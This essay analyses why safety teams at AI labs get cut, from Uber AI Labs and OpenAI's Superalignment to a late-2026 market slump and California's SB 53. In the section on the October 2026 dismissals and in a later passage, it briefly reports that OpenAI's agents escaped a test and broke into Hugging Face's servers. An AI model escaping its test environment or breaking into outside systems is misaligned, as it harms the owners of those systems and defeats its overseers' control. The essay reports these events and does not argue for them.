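Uber set up AI Labs in 2016. The lab was known for neuroevolution, which trains AI systems by copying the most successful ones with small random changes. It did long-horizon research at a company whose main business suddenly collapsed, though it wasn't a safety team.

According to *Uber's new plan* (Abril, 2020), Uber lost $8.5 billion in 2019, and its ride-hailing business shrank by 80% in April 2020, during the pandemic. In May it laid off 6,700 people, a quarter of its staff, to save about $1 billion a year, and closed AI Labs. TechCentral reported that Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive, told employees Uber had to become "a self-sustaining enterprise that no longer relies on new capital or investors".

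Uber still had about $8 billion in cash, so it could probably have afforded to keep a small lab. An analyst told Abril that the pandemic gave Uber more reason to make cuts it had arguably needed anyway. As at Bell Labs after the break-up, the slump may mainly have affected the timing of the cut.

Uber was also re-evaluating its self-driving unit, according to Layoffs.fyi (2020), but didn't close it that May. The unit had lost $499 million in 2019, presumably far more than AI Labs cost. But Toyota, Denso and SoftBank had invested in it, and it was working towards a product. That protected it only until December, when Uber sold it. Kenneth Stanley, a leading neuroevolution researcher at AI Labs, moved to OpenAI.

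### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Many technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose and advertising slowed. Meta, Twitter and Microsoft each closed a team that looked for harm in the company's own products. These teams worked mostly on problems such as bias and privacy, not on the dangers of future models.

Meta split up its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022. Its quarterly revenue had just fallen for the first time, by 1%, though it still made a $6.7 billion profit that quarter. Meta said it would continue the work within its product teams and that most of the staff would do similar work elsewhere in the company, but it didn't guarantee them jobs.

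Twitter was in much worse financial shape. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 with about $13 billion of loans that Twitter had to repay, and dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees a week later. Musk said there was no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. The layoffs included all or nearly all of the machine-learning ethics team, which had published evidence that Twitter's algorithm gave right-wing politicians more reach than left-wing ones in most of the countries studied. Critics doubted that anyone left at the company would do such work. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, later co-founded a non-profit that tests AI systems.

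Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts in January 2023, after making a profit of $73 billion in its latest financial year. Those laid off included the last seven members of its ethics and society team, the newsletter Platformer reported that March. The team had about 30 people in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them to other groups. At the time, a Microsoft vice president told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft was about to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI.

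| Team | What happened to it | Jobs cut across the company |
|---|---|---|
| Uber AI Labs, 2020 | Closed | 25% |
| Meta Responsible Innovation, 2022 | Split up, with most staff due to stay at Meta | 13%, two months later |
| Twitter machine-learning ethics, 2022 | All or nearly all dismissed | About 50% |
| Microsoft ethics and society, 2022–23 | Shrunk from about 30 people to 7, then closed | Just under 5% |

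The teams all fared worse than their companies did on average, but that alone doesn't show that companies singled out safety and ethics teams. If a company with 100 teams of equal size cuts 5% of its staff by closing five teams, those five lose everyone, whatever they worked on. To find out whether companies treated safety and ethics teams differently, we would also have to count the ones they kept.

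Microsoft is the only one of the four for which a rough count is possible. In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time. Seven dismissals would be about 2% of the whole group or 6% of the full-time staff, which is close to the company-wide figure. So Microsoft doesn't seem to have cut this work much more than other work, although it lost a team whose job was to question product designs.

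In the same period, Meta dissolved a long-term research group of about a dozen scientists who used AI to predict the shapes of proteins, a subject far from its advertising business. Some of them founded a company, EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million in 2024. Like the inventors of Ethernet, they had a result that investors could already see a use for.

### Superalignment and the 20% promise

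OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, a fixed amount that would become a much smaller share of the total as the company grew. OpenAI later put its capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025 (the industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw). If the 2023 figure is roughly what OpenAI had secured when it made the promise, the team's 20% was 0.04 gigawatts, or about 7% of the 2024 total and 2% of the 2025 total. OpenAI also never made clear how it would spread the computing power over the four years, so it could have given the team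 very little at first without breaking its promise.

Former employees told Fortune in May 2024 that the team had never come close to receiving the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it would spread the work across its research teams.

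OpenAI was losing money in 2024, but it had no trouble finding investors. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) notes that OpenAI's leaders had reorganised the company so that it could raise tens of billions of dollars for increasingly expensive models. Chips were harder to get than money, and a company can't always turn new funding into computing power within the month, so the Superalignment team was competing for chips with products that millions of people were waiting to use.

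Sutskever founded a company to work on safe AI. Leike went to Anthropic, as did John Schulman, who, like Sutskever, had co-founded OpenAI. By August 2024 around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring, estimated that their number had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

Kokotajlo couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but suspected that they shared a belief that OpenAI was close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks) and wasn't ready for the consequences. In an interview with Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks, and the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff. These complaints are about influence more than budgets. Three directors concerned with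 AGI safety had lost their seats in November 2023, when the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and then had to take him back.

Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as one of its leaders, weeks after dissolving the team. Such a committee can question a launch but doesn't do research.

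### Later changes at OpenAI and Meta

The table lists the main changes that OpenAI and Meta made between late 2023 and mid-2026, when neither had difficulty paying for research.

| Date | Change | Company's finances | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Meta splits up its Responsible AI team | Quarterly revenue up 23% in a year | Most moved to generative AI products |
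| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment | Share sale had valued it at over $80 billion | Leaders left; others joined research teams |
| October 2024 | OpenAI closes AGI Readiness | Had raised $6.6 billion three weeks earlier | Leader left; others moved within OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Meta cuts 600 AI jobs | Quarterly revenue up 26% in a year | Meta invited them to apply for other posts |
| February 2026 | OpenAI closes Mission Alignment | Share sale had valued it at $500 billion | Leader became "chief futurist"; others moved within OpenAI |
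| July 2026 | OpenAI puts safety teams under its research leadership | Preparing to list its shares | Head of safety systems left |

Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, a team that advised OpenAI on how well prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. OpenAI closed the team when Brundage resigned to work more independently and publish more freely. He later founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

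The few members of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team mostly explained the company's mission to employees and the public, although The Next Web calls the team the successor to Superalignment. Closing Mission Alignment after 16 months, which OpenAI described as a routine reorganisation, therefore ended much less safety research than closing Superalignment had.

In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, which included FAIR, the long-term research laboratory it had founded in 2013. That was about a sixth of the division but less than 1% of Meta's workforce. It isn't clear how many of the 600 worked at FAIR. Meta spared a new group building its next models, and had been hiring researchers for that group on enormous pay packages. Alexandr Wang, the head of the division, told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. FAIR's founder, Yann LeCun,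 announced in November that he was leaving to start a company.

Meta's treatment of FAIR looks more like American industry in the 1990s than in 2008. Meta was rapidly increasing its spending on AI, but it moved people and attention towards the models it wanted to release soon, so a FAIR researcher could have lost their job even as the AI budget grew every year.

OpenAI has also cut or reorganised work outside safety. In March 2026 it shut down Sora, a video generator losing an estimated $1 million a day in computing costs, as *Kevin Weil and Bill Peebles exit OpenAI* reports. It then folded OpenAI for Science, which built tools for researchers, into other research teams. OpenAI was concentrating on business customers and a single "superapp", and cutting back on what it called side quests. A safety team that loses computing power at such a company may be one of many groups that don't fit the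 current plan.

OpenAI's changes in July 2026 are harder to judge because the company kept most of the people. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. According to The Next Web, critics argued that a safety team has less power to delay a product if it reports to the people building it.

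The arguments for and against integration both seem reasonable, but for different kinds of work. People who test models for dangerous abilities are more useful when they have early access to the models. Integration is riskier for long-horizon research, including safety research, as Bell Labs' physicists found when Lucent tied them more closely to its product divisions.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe, and had described this as streamlining ahead of its share listing. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological risks, cyberattacks and other subjects separately, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI says these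 staff all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the risks together.

Preparedness had been changing for two years before that. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. By the following spring, a later leader had left the team and OpenAI was describing the work as spread across several teams. The loss of a single strong team therefore did not happen just in the weeks before the listing, and the listing may not have caused it.

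### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff around the start of October 2026, before AI share prices fell sharply. They were Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, and Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident that July. In that incident, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

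OpenAI said that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

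The three published a four-page letter on 8 October. Balesni wrote separately that OpenAI had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Korbak said the company gave its reason only verbally and that it concerned how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. Wang said OpenAI's reason was the use of an executive's email account. According to Wang, the company had granted access to the account for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't removed that access when asked.

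They also denied leaking concerns to The Information, a technology news site, about OpenAI's ability to monitor its newest model. Their letter urged OpenAI to keep its models easy to monitor and to honour its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. They worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing OpenAI's evidence. Both could be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Neither side mentions cost, and three salaries wouldn't matter to a company of OpenAI's size. But colleagues who see such dismissals may become more cautious about raising problems, which could weaken safety work even if its budget stays the same.

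In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In February 2021, when Google was very profitable, it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its ethical AI team, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Her co-lead, Timnit Gebru, had left two months earlier in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said she was fired, but Google described her departure as a resignation.

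Confidentiality rules may affect safety researchers more often than other staff, because their work can involve telling outsiders about a product's faults. Companies don't always cite confidentiality when they dismiss safety staff, though. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said the executive had discriminated against a male colleague, which the executive called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

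### Teams that grew

Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first seven or eight months of 2024, according to a summary of its work that its leaders published that August. If both figures are right, the team almost doubled in the period when OpenAI founded and dissolved its Superalignment team, though far fewer people heard about the growth.

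Microsoft's responsible AI staff also grew, from about 350 in 2023 to more than 400 by the following spring, over half of them full-time. Although the company got rid of its AI ethics team in 2023, it probably had more people working on responsible AI at the end of that year than at the start.

Some of the staff who left OpenAI joined Anthropic. Anthropic's website describes several safety research groups but doesn't give their sizes. They include an interpretability team, a Frontier Red Team that studies what advanced models mean for cybersecurity and biosecurity, and a Societal Impacts team that studies how people use AI. The company had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the company's filing to go public understates both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety.

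OpenAI has made cuts, but in April 2026 it also launched a fellowship that pays outside researchers to work independently on safety and alignment. Such fellowships are much cheaper than a permanent team and easier to end.

Current figures on safety teams are hard to find for any of these companies. Even a headcount would leave out computing power, which matters at least as much for experiments on large models. A team could double in size and get less done if each researcher had to wait three times as long for chips. A safety team's growth also needs to be compared with growth in the rest of the company. If a company grows from 1,000 to 4,000 people while its safety staff grows from 50 to 100, the safety share falls from 5% to 2.5%.

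News coverage misleads in the other direction. Suppose a company adds ten people to each of four safety teams and dissolves a fifth team of eight. It now has 32 more people working on safety, but reporters will write about the team of eight, particularly if its leader resigns publicly. Any list of closures compiled from the news, including the cases described here, therefore makes safety work look more fragile than it is.

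When researchers move between labs, the field as a whole may lose little. Leike continued to work on alignment at Anthropic, but he could no longer examine OpenAI's unreleased models or argue against launching them, so his move did nothing for the safety of OpenAI's products. Much research can be done elsewhere, but the work of protecting people from a company's products has to be done inside that company.

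### Why a boom can be hard on safety teams

A safety experiment becomes more expensive in a boom because the company could earn more by using the same chips to serve customers. Suppose an experiment needs 1,000 chips for a week, or 168,000 chip-hours. If each chip-hour could earn $2, the experiment costs the company $336,000 in lost earnings. If demand outruns supply and a chip-hour can earn $6, the same experiment costs about $1 million. This applies the opportunity-cost argument from the debate about recessions to a boom, and it is consistent with Charles and colleagues' finding that injuries at metal mines rose when prices were high.

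Managers' attention is similarly limited. Microsoft executives wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers before Google could respond. Meta rebuilt its AI division because its models had fallen behind. In both cases rivals were raising large sums and releasing products quickly, so the company was especially unwilling to give more time to a team that asked for it.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. The reports about Superalignment's unmet requests for chips fit it best. The other cases involve personal conflicts, disagreements about how dangerous AI is, and leaders whose departure left a small team without a purpose. Several of these causes often occurred together, and nobody has compared safety teams with other teams of the same size at the same companies.

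It is also unsurprising that most of the losses came in good years, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind built up much of their safety staff after 2020, and investors were eager to fund AI for nearly all of that time. Even if teams had closed at random, most closures would have happened during a boom. To find out whether safety teams are more at risk in a downturn, we would need to compare the rates of closure in good and bad years, but leading AI developers had hardly been through a bad year before the autumn of 2026. Uber and Twitter had been through one, but neither depended on selling advanced AI models or faced much pressure from customers or regulators to keep the teams it closed.

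## Which safety work at AI labs is most exposed in a market contraction

By early December 2026, AI share prices had been falling for two months, but OpenAI and Anthropic each still had roughly $130 billion or more, so neither was short of cash in the way many companies were in 2008. If one of them did have to save money, long-horizon safety research would probably be cut most, because no product launch depends on it, no law requires it, and few people would notice the loss for years. It would probably lose computing power before staff.

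### Where the money stood in early December

The Nasdaq set a record on 6 October, then fell 7.8% by the end of the month (Dina, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, 2026). The main US indexes reached seven-month lows on 19 November (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Stocks fell again on 4 December, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. South Korea's Kospi index, which includes many technology companies, lost 5.2% that day (Slashdot, *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off*, 2026).

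OpenAI is under the most obvious pressure. Its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own forecast, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). The company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). It first sought $30 billion from investors at a $1.4 trillion valuation, then lowered its target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By 6 November it had raised about $11 billion.

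But a person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it can spend all of that, the money would last just over three years at the rate it expects for 2027, even without new investment. These figures come from leaks, and leaked figures from AI start-ups often don't follow standard accounting rules.

Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Some of that went to existing shareholders who sold part of their holdings. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it, and that its business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

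Anthropic also reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. Around $80 billion of that arose because the company had become more valuable. It had borrowed money using notes that convert into shares, and had to record a loss when those shares went up.

Anthropic's main financial weakness is how much it has promised to pay for computing power. It has committed at least $475 billion to cloud companies, and chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic owes much of this no matter how few customers it has, while its customers can usually leave at short notice and by June had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

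If Anthropic spread $800 billion of commitments evenly over ten years, it would pay $80 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. So Anthropic can easily survive a bad year for AI shares, but it would be in serious trouble if its sales stopped growing for several years. Its commitments are a little like the debts that hurt companies in 2008, because they must be paid whether or not business is good.

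Google DeepMind doesn't have to persuade investors to fund it, because it belongs to Alphabet, which earned about $100 billion in profit in 2024. DeepMind's budget depends on those profits and on how Alphabet's managers divide them. Dina notes that Alphabet's shares fell 12% in a day after its October results, but this has no direct effect on that budget. DeepMind is therefore the best protected of the three against a shortage of investors' money, though a profitable parent can still decide to cut research, as Pfizer did in 2011.

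### Why a lower share price is not a shortage of cash

When one investor sells an Anthropic share to another, Anthropic's bank balance doesn't change. The price matters when a company sells new shares, and even then it often matters less than one might expect. OpenAI has to sell about 1.4% of itself to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and 1.6% at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

The bigger danger is that investors won't buy enough shares at any price the company will accept. Some of OpenAI's investors reduced their commitments in October as AI shares fell. Falling share prices can also drain cash. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, and if those lose value, the companies may have to raise salaries to keep people. Suppliers whose own shares have fallen may also become less willing to wait for payment.

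A company with plenty of cash can also cut research to meet a profit forecast. Anthropic now has analysts and public shareholders judging its results every quarter, and OpenAI plans to go public in 2027.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any cuts to safety work in response to the sell-off. An unannounced cut at any of these labs would be hard to detect from outside, especially if it reduced computing power rather than jobs. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes a report that OpenAI wants employees to focus on short-term revenue rather than user growth. That is a bad sign for any group whose work won't earn money soon.

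OpenAI also has fewer optional projects left to cut. Besides Sora and OpenAI for Science, it had closed or downgraded its hardware work by July, according to ifeng's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026). Its managers may have to consider cutting safety research sooner than they would have a year ago.

### Rating each kind of safety work

Companies in other industries tended to keep work that a product needed, that the law required, or whose neglect would soon cost them money. They also protected development that helped them keep up with rivals. The table applies these tests to the main kinds of safety work. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has yet observed a leading AI lab in a long cash shortage.

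| Work | Does a product need it? | Does the law require it? | Can the company stop and restart it? | Do rivals make it harder to cut? | How soon would neglect show? | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User safeguards, such as filters for dangerous requests | Yes | In part | Not while the product is on sale | Yes, business customers can go elsewhere | Days or weeks | Low |
| Testing before release | Yes | In some places | Not easily near a launch | No, rivals add pressure to finish quickly | Weeks or months | Low for the activity, medium for its depth |
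| Monitoring of models in use | Mostly | In part | Yes, by checking less | Slightly | Months | Medium |
| Policy and governance | Indirectly | In part | Yes, but contacts and trust take time to rebuild | Slightly | Months, or when a government objects | Medium |
| Interpretability and other long-horizon research | Rarely | No | Easy to stop, slow to restart | Hardly | Years | High |
| Grants and fellowships for outside researchers | No | No | Yes, when the current round ends | No | Years | High |

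Long-horizon research does badly on nearly every test. Its one advantage is that a good team is hard to rebuild, which gives a far-sighted company a reason to keep it. But the industrial scientists who lost their jobs in 2008 were also hard to replace, so this may not be enough.

A company can end grants to outsiders without laying anyone off, but the grants cost so little that ending them would barely reduce expenses as large as OpenAI's.

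Testing before release is unlikely to disappear, since the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. But a company can meet that requirement with three weeks of testing instead of three months, use fewer outside experts, or stop once a model has passed the standard tests. A lab in a hurry to earn revenue has a strong reason to reduce testing in these ways, and outsiders would struggle to notice until something went wrong.

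Managers can easily see what monitoring costs. In August, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). At that rate, monitoring a job that uses $10 million of computing power costs another $2 million. A company might save about $1 million by checking half as much activity, without closing a team or announcing anything.

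Policy staff's exposure to cuts is the hardest to rate because one department may include people doing two different jobs. A lab has good reason to keep staff who can talk to governments while AI laws are being written. It might be less keen to pay those who write limits on what the lab itself may do.

The ratings also differ somewhat between companies. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and it presents itself to customers and recruits as the responsible lab. Cutting its best-known safety research would therefore damage a reputation it uses to attract both. But three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Reputation also gives much less protection to research the public doesn't hear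 about.

### How AI labs differ from older laboratories

In 2008, salaries made up about two-thirds of what companies saved by cutting R&D. AI labs spend much more on computing power than on people. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for R&D in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. That is almost $4 million a year for each of its employees, including those who do no research.

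A lab that wants to save money on safety research has little reason to start by cutting jobs. Suppose a team of 50 people costs $1 million per person each year, or $50 million, and uses 10,000 chips that each cost $2 an hour, or $175 million a year. Taking away half the chips would save about $88 million, more than the whole team's salaries. The team would keep its name, leader and members, but it could run only half as many experiments.

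Labs also buy computing power under long contracts, which can help or hurt safety research. If customers leave, safety researchers may be able to use the idle chips and could end up with more computing power than they had in the boom.

However, the lab may be able to rent its spare chips to someone else. Anthropic buys computing power from Alphabet and SpaceXAI, which both build their own AI models, so AI companies are evidently willing to sell it to a rival. If a rival would pay for the chips, using them for an experiment is expensive again because the lab gives up the rent.

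Computing contracts that can't be cancelled do more harm if a lab runs short of cash. For example, a lab might spend $20 billion a year, including $15 billion on computing power it can't cancel. If it had to cut its spending by 10%, or $2 billion, the whole cut would have to come from the other $5 billion, reducing it by 40%. That $5 billion includes salaries, outside grants and short-term computing contracts, so jobs would be at risk even though chips cost more than staff.

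Another difference is that safety research often improves products. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers) partly to make AI systems do what people intend. It later became one of the main reasons chatbots were useful enough to sell. Business customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files or lies about having finished a task, so a lab can justify a good deal of work on such behaviour by pointing to sales.

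This protects safety research as a whole better than Bell Labs' physicists were protected, but unevenly. A lab under pressure will tend to keep projects that make the next model more reliable and drop those about models that don't exist yet. Researchers may also describe their work in commercial terms to save it, and then find that managers expect commercial results. Something similar happened when Lucent asked its atomic physicists to explain their value to communications.

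Finally, AI systems now do part of the research. In September, OpenAI reported 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). An agent's workday probably isn't equal to a person's, but if it were, AI would be doing about three-quarters of the work. The ratio may also be quite different for safety research.

Automation changes what a cut would do. A team that lost a third of its people could keep up much of its output if it still had enough chips to run agents. Losing its chips would hurt it more than it would have hurt an older laboratory, even if it kept all its people. Managers may also be more willing to cut a team if they think they can rebuild it quickly by adding agents later. They may be wrong if the scarce resource is a few people who know which questions are worth asking.

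### An illustration: cutting a safety budget by a fifth

In the hypothetical budget below, a lab must cut its safety spending from 100 units to 80. It can cut everything by 20%, or it can spare the work its products depend on.

| Work | Before | Equal cuts | Release-linked work spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release testing and monitoring | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| User safeguards | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| Long-horizon research | 35 | 28 | 15 |
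| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

If a lab cuts a safety budget of 100 units by 20 and spares testing and safeguards, long-horizon research falls from 35 units to 15, a loss of 57%. Its share of the safety budget falls from 35% to 19%. The lab could truthfully say that it had cut safety spending by a fifth without cutting the work that protects its users.

A real lab's cuts would probably fall between equal cuts and those in the last column. In 2008, the companies with debts to refinance cut research about nine times as deeply as development. If this lab applied the same ratio to long-horizon research and release-linked work, long-horizon research would lose about 48% and the rest about 5%. That is much closer to the last column than to equal cuts, though it is only a rough guide because the 2008 estimates are imprecise.

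Long-horizon research can also lose more than half its funding without any cut to the total safety budget. Suppose the budget stays at 100 units, but the lab releases models more often and a new law requires more tests, so release testing needs 60 units instead of 40. If user safeguards stay at 25, long-horizon research again falls from 35 to 15.

Long contracts for chips can limit how much cash a lab saves by cutting research. If 25 of the 35 units for long-horizon research pay for chips that the lab can't return, closing the whole programme would save only 10 units of cash. To recover more, the lab would have to rent the chips out or give them to a team that can earn money with them. A lab that needs cash this month might therefore cut something else, while a lab that needs more chips for its customers would have a strong reason to close the programme.

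Safety's share of a lab's spending also matters. If a lab spends 5% of its budget on safety, cutting that by a fifth reduces total spending by only 1%. That saving is too small to rescue any lab's finances, so a deep cut to safety research would mostly reflect how much its managers valued the research.

### Would a crash help or harm safety?

Some writers on AI safety forums argue that a crash would make AI safer even if labs cut their safety research. Their main reason is that a crash would also slow work on more capable models, which depends much more on investors' money than safety research does. If dangerous models arrive later, researchers have more time to prepare for them.

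How much more time they would need depends on the cuts. Suppose that dangerous models are four years away and that a lab spends 35 units a year on long-horizon research, as in the illustration. It would spend 140 units before they arrive. If an equal cut reduces this to 28 units a year, the lab needs five years to do as much research, so a one-year delay in dangerous models makes up for the cut. If the lab instead spares its release-linked work and spends only 15 units a year on long-horizon research, it needs more than nine years, so a crash would have to delay dangerous models by over five years to make up for the cut.

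This arithmetic leaves out a lot, including other people's safety research and the possibility that a year's work on the models of 2030 may teach researchers more than a year's work on today's. But it shows why the fact that a crash would slow everyone down doesn't settle the question. The delay has to be long compared with the damage to research, and research is easier to cut.

A better argument for the optimists is that a crash could slow all the labs at once. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the industry to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing indicates that the company won't pace its development unless the whole industry takes part. Investors could impose a common slowdown without anyone having to negotiate it.

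The sell-off so far hasn't affected the labs equally. Share prices fell together, but Anthropic raised a record sum during the decline, and Google can draw on its parent's profits. OpenAI, by contrast, has flat revenue and hesitant investors, and its rivals are strong enough to take its customers. Evidence from 2008 suggests that a company in this position protects development and cuts research. OpenAI would have even less reason than usual to delay a model for more testing if it expected the model to revive its sales.

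The study of metal mines suggests that losing customers would ease the pressure on AI companies to rush out new models, while losing investors would not. These companies still have plenty of demand. ChatGPT, for example, passed 100 million paying users in December.

Spare money can also make a company more cautious. In August, OpenAI paused some training of advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Its sales were growing quickly and it could afford to wait. The same decision might be much harder after two months of missed targets, even though the company would still have the cash.

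Regulation is harder to predict. The forum writers expect that a weaker industry would have less influence over politicians and face a angrier public. This seems plausible, but crashes mostly lead to financial rules. After the dot-com crash and the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed a law on company accounts. Senator Elizabeth Warren has already written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that the company's listing could bring risk into the financial system. A government facing job losses might also want to help AI companies recover, and some politicians would conclude that the technology was never as powerful as people feared.

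A crash would free some researchers to do other work. Universities, non-profits and government institutes can't match what AI labs pay, but if the labs stopped recruiting, they might be able to hire very good people, much as Bell Labs did in the 1930s. However, a lot of the money for independent safety research comes from people who made fortunes in technology, so donors may have less to give when there are more people to hire. Researchers who left the labs would also lose access to the most advanced unreleased models, which some safety work needs.

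A crash would leave behind data centres full of chips, even if the companies that paid for them went bankrupt. New owners could buy the data centres cheaply and rent out the chips for less. That would help safety researchers who can't afford large experiments now, but also anyone who wanted to train a powerful model, including developers with no safety team. After the telecom crash, cheap leftover fibre-optic cable carried internet traffic for many years. Chips go out of date much faster, so this effect would probably fade within a few years, unless the crash was short and the chips were still among the best available when investors came back.

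A mild contraction looks worse for safety than either a boom or a deep crash, at least when the harm to safety work is weighed against any slowdown in AI development. It can push managers towards short-term revenue and away from long-horizon research while leaving them enough money to keep training larger models. A deep crash would do more damage to safety teams, but it might also delay dangerous models long enough to matter. The contraction between October and early December 2026 was much closer to the mild kind.

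## What could protect safety teams from cuts

No AI safety law in force in December 2026 sets how many safety researchers a company must employ or how much it must spend on them. The laws mainly support testing and reporting, which are already among the kinds of work less likely to be cut. Long-horizon research depends on the people who control a company and on outside donors, and much of the donors' wealth is in AI shares.

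### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 calculations, which should include all the leading labs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these companies to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and decide whether a model is safe to release. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

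A company would find it hard to close its testing team altogether, because somebody has to do the work. But each company writes its own framework and can change it to require less testing, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 could also protect long-horizon research, but only if a company includes its research commitments in the framework it publishes, which it then has to follow. If OpenAI had put its promise of 20% of its computing power in such a document, it would probably have had to keep the promise or explain publicly why it was dropping it. Unfortunately, this also gives a company's lawyers a good reason to keep such promises out.

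The law protects safety staff from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Because it protects only people who report a danger, it wouldn't stop a company from laying off an interpretability team to save money.

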